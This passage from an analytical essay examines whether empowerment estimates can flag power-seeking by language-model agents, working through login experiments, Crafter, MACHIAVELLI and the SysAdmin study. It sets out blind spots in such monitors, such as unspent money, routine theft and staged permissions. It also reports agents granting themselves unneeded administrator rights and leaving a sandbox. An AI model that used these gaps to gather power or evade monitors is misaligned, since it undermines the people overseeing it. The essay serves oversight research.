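For a monitor, the spread of individual scores matters more than the averages. The p-value for usernames implies that the scores of invalid usernames have a standard deviation of about 1.3 bits. The p-value for passwords allows a standard deviation of up to about 1.2 bits. If password scores were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a randomly chosen valid password would outscore a randomly chosen invalid one only 58% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, it would do so 70% of the time.

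The comparison also covers only the typing of credentials. A monitor would have to pick out a login from all the searches, clicks and page changes in a run, and Song and colleagues don't report how those scored, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The closest available figure is GPT-4o's average over all its actions on the ordinary version of the site, which was 0.46 bits, higher than the 0.365 bits for valid login entries. The two figures probably come from separately trained estimators, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a login may not stand out from ordinary browsing.

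The agent had to log in to do its tasks, and its instructions told it where to find the credentials. The experiment therefore tests whether the score responds to access, but doesn't test whether the score differs between permitted access and a break-in. The definition of empowerment doesn't include permission, so an agent that stole the same password and typed it in the same situation would get the same score.

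### What an exact score would show

Suppose an estimator had no error at all. The score of an action would then be a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

score(s, a) = D( P(S₊ | s, a) ‖ P(S₊ | s) )

This is the average extra surprise, in bits, for an observer who expected the futures that usually follow state s and instead sees those that follow action a. The score therefore depends on both what the agent usually does and what the action leads to.

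Take a login form that allows only one attempt. A right password opens the administration panel, a wrong one locks the account for good, and the sampled future always comes after the attempt. Let q be the probability that the agent types the right password. Before the attempt, the observer expects

P(S₊ | s) = q · P(S₊ | right) + (1 − q) · P(S₊ | wrong)

A page inside the panel can only follow a right password. Its probability after a right password is therefore 1/q times what the observer expected, whichever page it is. The same reasoning applies to a wrong password, so the two scores are

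score(right) = log₂ (1/q)

score(wrong) = log₂ (1/(1 − q))

If the agent types the right password 75% of the time, a successful attempt scores 0.42 bits and a failed one scores 2 bits. The weighted average, 0.81 bits, is the agent's effective empowerment at the form. An agent that is right only 1% of the time scores 6.64 bits when it succeeds. An agent that is always right scores zero, as does any agent whose choice never varies.

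These formulas don't include the number of pages behind the login, so a successful login scores 0.42 bits whether the panel has one page or ten thousand. A monitor that looked for high exact scores would flag a competent agent's rare failures and miss its successful logins.

This problem extends beyond passwords, because the observer's expectation always includes the futures that follow the action. An action that the agent chooses 90% of the time, like the usual click on the page with four links, can't score more than 0.15 bits, however much it affects what happens next.

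Comparing an agent's futures with those of other agents could avoid this problem. If only one in a thousand earlier runs logged in, a successful login would score about 10 bits against that baseline, even if the new agent logs in every time. But the same comparison would flag any outcome that was rare in the earlier runs, including harmless ones such as an unusual error page.

### Why the measured scores look different

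In the one-attempt example with a 75% success rate, failure scores higher than success, whereas EELMA's estimates are higher for success. But 75% is the share of rollouts that succeeded, and only 48% of the passwords GPT-4o typed were right. At a 48% success rate, the example gives nearly equal scores of 1.06 bits for a right password and 0.94 for a wrong one. EELMA's mean estimates were 0.210 bits for right passwords and −0.152 for wrong ones.

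#### Retries

On the real site, the agent could evidently try again after a wrong password. Suppose each attempt takes one step, a wrong password leads back to the same form, and the agent stays in the panel once it gets in. If γ = 0.9 and one attempt in ten has the right password, a successful attempt scores 0.59 bits and a failed one only 0.01, because the observer already expected the agent to spend most of its time at the form.

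Retries don't always make success score higher than failure. If the agent is right on three attempts in four, success scores 0.01 bits and failure 0.04, because an agent that fails will soon get in anyway. GPT-4o's success rate per typed password, 48%, lies between the rates in these two examples. But it also spent steps typing usernames and probably looking for the credentials, so its chance of getting in at any one step was lower than 48%.

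#### Knowledge that the page doesn't show

As in the earlier password example, the login form looks the same whether or not the agent remembers the password. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes its websites as deterministic, so whether a login succeeds depends on what the agent types, which depends on what it remembers.

Suppose an agent knows the password on one in five visits to the form and always uses it when it does. On the other visits, it guesses wrongly or leaves. For an observer who sees only the form, the surprise is 2.32 bits for the right password and 0.32 bits for a wrong guess. Both scores would again be zero if the state included the agent's memory.

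This gives the same order as the experiment, but it changes what a high score means. Typing the password reveals that the agent obtained it earlier. A monitor could still use that information but would get it late, because the agent obtained the password when it read the credentials page.

#### Errors in the estimator

The average of −0.152 bits for invalid passwords can't be exact, because true scores are never negative. Raising it to zero would shrink the gap between valid and invalid passwords from 0.36 to 0.21 bits.

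The training data may explain such an error. The valid password is always the same text, but the invalid ones may be many different texts that each occur only once or twice, which would leave EELMA few examples of what follows each one. The unknown offset in EELMA's scores could also differ between valid and invalid passwords.

The username scores are a further sign that the estimates include something besides the effect of logging in. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid usernames. They explain that a valid username achieves nothing without the right password, so the password is more critical. But valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords (0.448 against 0.210 bits), which this explanation doesn't predict.

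Both valid and invalid usernames scored higher than the corresponding passwords, which may be because the next page contains a copy of the username. Browsers normally display a typed username but hide a typed password behind dots. The published results aren't enough to confirm this explanation. One test would be to remove the contents of form fields from the observations and train the estimator again.

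### The influence of an act and the access it gives

Song and colleagues expected empowerment to increase at login because an authenticated agent can access much more of the site. That reasoning is about the agent's situation after login, but they scored the act of typing, and either quantity can rise while the other falls.

A direct measure of the gain would compare the potential empowerment of the states before and after the action:

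gain(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · E(s′) − E(s)

The sum is over the possible next states. E is potential empowerment, which Ji and colleagues describe in *Scaling Empowered Agents* as a measure of how good a state is.

When the form allows one attempt, an agent that knows the password can either get in or lock the account, so its potential empowerment one step ahead is 1 bit. If the panel has 16 pages, each one click away from any other, the agent has log₂ 16 = 4 bits once it is inside. It has none if the account is locked.

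| Action | Score of the action | Gain in potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Right password, from an agent that is right 75% of the time | 0.42 bits | +3 bits |
| Right password, from an agent that is always right | 0 bits | +3 bits |
| Wrong password, from an agent that is right 75% of the time | 2 bits | −1 bit |

The wrong password scores highest, although it takes away the agent's options. If the panel had 1,024 pages, the gain from a correct password would be 9 bits, but the scores would stay the same.

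The grid world with a key in *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows the same difference. An agent trained to seek potential empowerment consistently picks up the key, so picking it up would have a state-action score near zero, even though it increases the agent's potential empowerment.

Calculating the scores with the best mix of actions wouldn't solve the problem. Ji and colleagues prove that when a set of skills achieves potential empowerment, every skill in use has futures equally far from the average future, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same holds for single actions. At the login form, the best mix chooses the right and wrong passwords equally often, and each scores 1 bit. The scores then measure the agent's control at the form, but they don't show which password gives it more control afterwards.

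#### A definition based on later states

Judging an action by the states it leads to is also closer to how researchers have defined power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as the reward that an agent could earn from the next step onwards if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

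V*(s) is the largest discounted reward that any policy could earn from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. An action seeks more power than an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. MATS also uses the word POWER for what EELMA is meant to quantify, but EELMA's score for an action doesn't compare the states that different actions lead to.

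Suppose every page has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent can stay on any page it chooses, and γ is close to 1. The panel's POWER is then the expected maximum of 16 random numbers, which is 16/17, or about 0.94. A locked account has a POWER of 0.5, because the agent can only get the reward of the page it is on. Typing the right password therefore counts as seeking more power than typing a wrong one, no matter how often the agent types the right one.

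Potential empowerment and POWER don't always agree. Turner and colleagues construct two environments where, for any number of steps, an agent can reach as many states in one as in the other. In one, it can choose an intermediate state and a later one independently, but in the other its first choice restricts the second. Empowerment over endpoints is the same in both, but POWER is higher where the choices are independent. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring information about whole trajectories might correct this mismatch.

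#### When does the agent gain power?

When the estimate rises depends on how many steps ahead the calculation looks. With a horizon of two steps, an agent at the form that knows the password can reach any of the panel's 16 pages or lock the account, so its empowerment is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The estimate rises when the agent reads the password. Typing it into the form adds nothing, because the calculation already counts these outcomes. With a longer horizon the estimate rises earlier, and if the agent's instructions include the address of the credentials page, as GPT-4o's did, it may include most of the increase from the start.

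The calculation also has to account for what the agent doesn't know. The right password is one of the texts an agent could type, so a maximum over every possible policy includes typing it, even if the agent has no way of knowing it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win.

Their solution is to replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five final states. Three are easy to reach, but to reach either of the other two, the agent would have to find one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 0.83 if it knows how to reach all five. Reading a password would raise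 this version of POWER even though the website stays the same.

Measuring such a gain in a language model agent would require new rollouts, such as branches from a saved state, and a state that includes what the agent remembers.

Song and colleagues could make a simpler comparison without new rollouts. EELMA's average score over all the actions in a state estimates that state's effective empowerment, so they could compare the average at the login form with the average on the panel's first page. The average might well rise after login, because the 182 tasks send the agent to different parts of the site. But this comparison would still miss an agent that gains access to the whole panel and then always takes the same route through it.

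## Would it flag money, permissions and other gains in power?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether empowerment estimates rise when an agent that works with text or tools gains money, permissions or computing power. The login experiment, which covered access to one website, comes closest. Otherwise, the answer has to rely on worked examples, an experiment in a survival game, and studies that labelled power-seeking in other ways.

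### A purse of money

Suppose an agent runs errands in an online shop. Without money, it can order any of four free samples. Somebody then gives it a purse, which lets it buy any one of 16 other products instead. If every order works and arrives within the horizon, the number of distinguishable outcomes rises from 4 to 20, and potential empowerment rises by

log₂ 20 − log₂ 4 ≈ 4.32 − 2 = 2.32 bits

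Effective empowerment doesn't change when an agent gains money but doesn't spend it. An agent that keeps ordering each free sample a quarter of the time has 2 bits, however much money it holds. If it buys something on 5% of its visits, choosing evenly among the 16 products, it still has only 2.39 bits. Because EELMA estimates effective empowerment, it would not flag an agent that saves up money, although a monitor should catch hoarding.

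Regular theft would be just as hard to detect, because a transfer that an agent makes at the same point in every run never varies, so its exact score is zero.

The unspent money would raise an estimate of potential empowerment, but how much depends on what the agent could already do. The 16 products add 2.32 bits for an agent with four options and 0.02 bits for an agent with 1,000. The estimate would therefore barely rise for an agent with broad access, which probably needs more watching than a tightly restricted one.

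Whether a gain is flagged also depends on how far ahead the sampled futures lie. If an order takes six steps to arrive, 53% of them are far enough ahead to include its arrival with γ = 0.9, but only 1.6% are with γ = 0.5. Real money can sit in an account until weeks after a typical run has ended, so the estimate could miss what the money later makes possible.

Whoever measures empowerment also has to decide whether the agent's balance counts as an outcome. If it does, an agent with $1,000 that can give away any whole number of dollars can produce 1,001 different balances, which is about 10 bits of empowerment. Counting in cents raises this to 16.6 bits. Counting only purchases avoids this dependence on the unit, but then a transfer to an accomplice adds nothing to the estimate.

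Permissions raise the same problems as money, and some permissions take effect in stages. Suppose an agent can open four files and gains the right to grant itself access to 60 more. In one step, it can open one of the four files or use the new right, so its potential empowerment rises from 2 to 2.3 bits. In two steps, it can reach any of the 64 files, so its potential empowerment is about 6 bits. A monitor with a short horizon would score this right roughly the same as access to one extra file.

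Gains in computing power are even harder to detect, because EELMA averages over actions. An agent that runs ten times as fast, or as ten copies, can do ten times as much in a day with the same number of bits per action. The estimate would change only if the extra computing power changed what individual actions achieve, for example by letting the agent finish a calculation that used to run out of time.

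### Bits don't measure stakes

An agent that can open any of sixteen trivial help pages has 4 bits of potential empowerment. An agent that can only choose whether to stop a company's main server has 1 bit. Letting the first agent also stop the server would raise its total from 4 to 4.09 bits, while giving it sixteen more help pages instead would raise it to 5.

Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, noting that in a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

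Recording only which servers are running would exclude the help pages, but a switch for a test machine would still count as much as one for the payment system. Somebody has to weight each outcome to tell them apart.

### Influence over people

The definition of empowerment includes any effect that appears in the state, which can include indirect influence over what other agents believe, decide and do. Song and colleagues also say that empowerment doesn't capture this influence, but that is too strong as a statement about the definition. Suppose that on half of its runs, an agent asks a manager to approve a payment. The manager approves 90% of the time when asked and 10% of the time otherwise. If the decision appears in the later text, the agent's choice of whether to ask carries 0.53 bits of information about it.

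Much influence over people never appears in the transcript. If the manager decides after the run has ended, or tells a colleague by phone, the measured influence is zero. A change in the manager's beliefs may not affect anything observable for months.

A measure of power can instead include a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose one for humans. They consider many goals that a person might have and calculate the probability V(g) that the person would reach each goal g, given assumptions about other people's habits, social norms and limited rationality. The person's power in bits is

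W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable control. Somebody who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so the purse again adds 2.32 bits, spent or unspent.

The two measures differ when control is unreliable. Suppose a person can choose which of two coins to toss, and the four possible results are all different. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the choice determines which two results are possible. But the person can get any particular result only half the time, so with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

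Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase people's power. They don't propose the measure for monitoring agents, but it might be useful for that. An agent that takes over an administrator's account leaves the administrator able to reach fewer goals, so a fall in people's power could be a warning sign even when the agent's own gain is hard to see. But calculating the measure requires a model of the world with the people in it, and the formula gives every goal the same weight, so it doesn't solve the problem of stakes.

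### What empowerment-seeking agents collect in Crafter

The clearest evidence about resources comes from the survival game Crafter, where Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximise potential empowerment over the 12 features of the player's inventory. In each training episode, one policy searched for a promising state for 100 steps, then a randomly chosen skill ran for up to 900. The first policy's only reward was the empowerment estimate, which depended on how well a classifier could identify skills from the resulting inventory.

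Ji and colleagues trained five agents in this way and tested them in 128 new worlds. They counted how many of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, each agent unlocked. After a billion steps of training, the agents consistently unlocked seven or eight per run. The best earlier methods for exploring without a task reward reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training.

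In one run, the agent gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword before the switch to a skill. Different skills then led it to collect stone, plant a tree, build a furnace or fight. Early in training, some agents built a "house" of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

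Ji and colleagues also plotted the empowerment estimate within single episodes, and it rose while the agent gathered materials. A monitor would need this pattern, but the plots show one trained agent per environment, and the houses are selected examples.

The choice of inventory also makes the result less surprising. The classifier could tell skills apart only by the items the agent carried, so an agent that collected nothing could hardly score. This may also partly explain the houses, because placing a plant or a table uses up materials, which changes the inventory and makes skills easier to tell apart.

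Another test by Ji and colleagues suggests that some of the gathering came from how they trained the skills. A valid estimate requires subtracting a log-mean-exp term from the classifier's score, much like the correction that EELMA's scores need. The term also discourages exploration, so the main version left it out at first and phased it in later. Agents trained without the term throughout unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, while agents trained with it from the start unlocked far fewer. But without the term, the scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment.

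These experiments show that an agent built to seek empowerment over its inventory will gather things. Monitoring requires the converse, that the estimate rises when any agent gathers things, whatever its reason. Ji and colleagues could estimate potential empowerment because their agents practised for two billion steps in a fast simulator, which nobody can do on a live website.

### Text games with labels for power

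Testing the reverse in text requires scenes already labelled for who holds or uses power. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, has such labels. Alexander Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026) describes it as 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 scenes. The agent reads a scene and picks an action from a short list. GPT-4 labelled the scenes for the player's physical, economic and social impact, the wellbeing of the characters, and ethical violations. Three experts labelled 2,000 scenes as a check, and GPT-4's combined labels were better than crowdworkers' labels in 16 of 18 categories.

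Pan distinguishes the resources a player holds, the player's expected impact, and the player's actual impact in a given run. The benchmark reports the last of these, which he calls exercised power, by counting the scenes in which the player has an effect on energy, money, wellbeing or social influence. Compared with an agent that chose at random, one trained to collect achievements exercised 8% more power and GPT-4 exercised 1% less. These differences are small, especially since Pan knew that pursuing achievements in the 30 test games tends to cause harm.

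Exercised power doesn't match effective or potential empowerment well. A player who always bribes the guard exercises economic power in that scene but has no effective empowerment there. A rich player who never spends anything may have a great deal of potential empowerment while exercising no economic power.

The player's resources are a better match for potential empowerment. The games store the player's statistics in variables, which Pan sorted into categories of resource. Researchers could check whether an estimate rises in the scenes after one of these variables goes up. Each scene offers a short list of actions, so it would also be practical to branch from a scene and try every option.

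Pan avoids calculating the power of resources because resources interact. For example, nuclear launch codes and a warhead are far more powerful together than either is alone, so adding their separate values would be wrong. Potential empowerment handles this case correctly. A player with only the codes or only the warhead can't launch anything, but a player with both can choose whether to launch, which is 1 bit. However, a player choosing between two hats also has 1 bit, even though that choice matters far less.

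### A judge that knows the task

In more recent work, a language model judged whole transcripts for power-seeking. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models worked as system administrators on a sandboxed Linux computer. Each model completed ten runs of ten tasks, such as configuring remote login, under each of four prompts, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Some of the prompts threatened termination if too many tests failed.

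They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. In one of their examples, the agent has to create a user who can read log files. Creating the user is fine, but the agent is seeking power if it also gives itself full administrator rights that need no password. An empowerment estimate can't make this distinction, because neither the definition of empowerment nor EELMA's input includes what the task requires.

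The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the prompts, the commands and the agents' stated reasoning. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. Changes to the environment beyond the task were the most common kind of flagged behavior, averaging 2.38% of the maximum score. Acquiring resources averaged 0.87%, and increasing autonomy, which includes taking unnecessary privileges, averaged 0.27%.

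Of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate of flagged tasks. It often finished a task and started the next one in the queue before receiving any instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy.

They corrected the raw rate for the judge's mistakes with the formula

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of tasks the judge flagged, q₁ is the share of real cases it flags, and q₀ is the share of harmless tasks it does not flag. With q₀ = 2,749/2,760 and q₁ = 1, the corrected rate is 40/2,800, or 1.43%.

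The perfect detection rate is partly an assumption. The reviewers checked 51 random tasks that the judge hadn't flagged, then some more, found nothing wrong, and treated all 2,749 unflagged tasks as harmless. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of 51 still allows for up to about 157 missed cases. If there were that many, the judge would have caught only a fifth of the total. The extra checks lower that limit, but Azarm and colleagues don't say how many they made. The judge did flag all 40 runs in which they explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and keep going despite termination signals, but this is weak evidence that it would catch subtler cases.

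The results for permissions are probably too low. The judge had been flagging too much, so Azarm and colleagues tuned it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice.

### How many flags would be right?

If power-seeking is as rare as these results suggest, even a fairly accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 tasks involve power-seeking, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

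- correct flags: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alarms: 980 × 0.1 = 98
- share of flags that are right: 18/116, or about 15%

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half of the flags to be right. The SysAdmin judge's rate was 0.4% (it wrongly flagged 11 of the 2,760 tasks assumed to be harmless), which is why most of its flags were right.

A detection rate of 90% with 10% false alarms is also an optimistic assumption for EELMA. If its scores for dangerous and harmless tasks overlapped as much as its scores for valid and invalid passwords may have in the login experiment, it would have to flag about 70% of the harmless tasks to catch 90% of the dangerous ones. Only 2.5% of the flagged tasks would then be dangerous.

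Scoring every action separately adds false alarms. If each harmless action independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten actions has a 65% chance of at least one.

### Use as a first screen

A screen can be useful even if only 15% of its flags are right. In the example, reviewers would read 116 transcripts instead of 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 real cases. A slower, more careful human or machine judge could then look at what each task required.

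Measuring empowerment doesn't require a list of dangerous acts, so it might catch an unexpected gain in control, such as through a scheduled job that happens to run with another user's rights. Song and colleagues suggest it as "preliminary screening" for influential behaviour, but note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why the difference matters. He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad is criticising arguments that AI will disempower humanity, but the distinction also applies to monitoring,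 because an estimate of potential empowerment indicates what an agent could do, not whether it will do it.

Effective empowerment is closer to behaviour but doesn't reveal intent either. Qwen's estimate on the Reddit tasks was high partly because the model kept leaving the sandbox, apparently through confusion. Competent work can also score high. A good administrator restarts services, edits settings and creates accounts as the job demands, which has more lasting effects than a bad administrator's failed commands. A monitor for influence may therefore flag the most useful agents most often.

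It can still be useful to know what an agent is able to do, whatever it intends. A company might want to know which of its agents could stop the payment system, even if none has ever tried. For money and formal permissions, though, it is simpler to read the account balance and the access list and raise an alarm when either changes. That would catch money an agent has gained but not spent, which EELMA would miss. An empowerment estimate could help detect gains that no such record covers, but records do cover Crafter's inventory and website logins.
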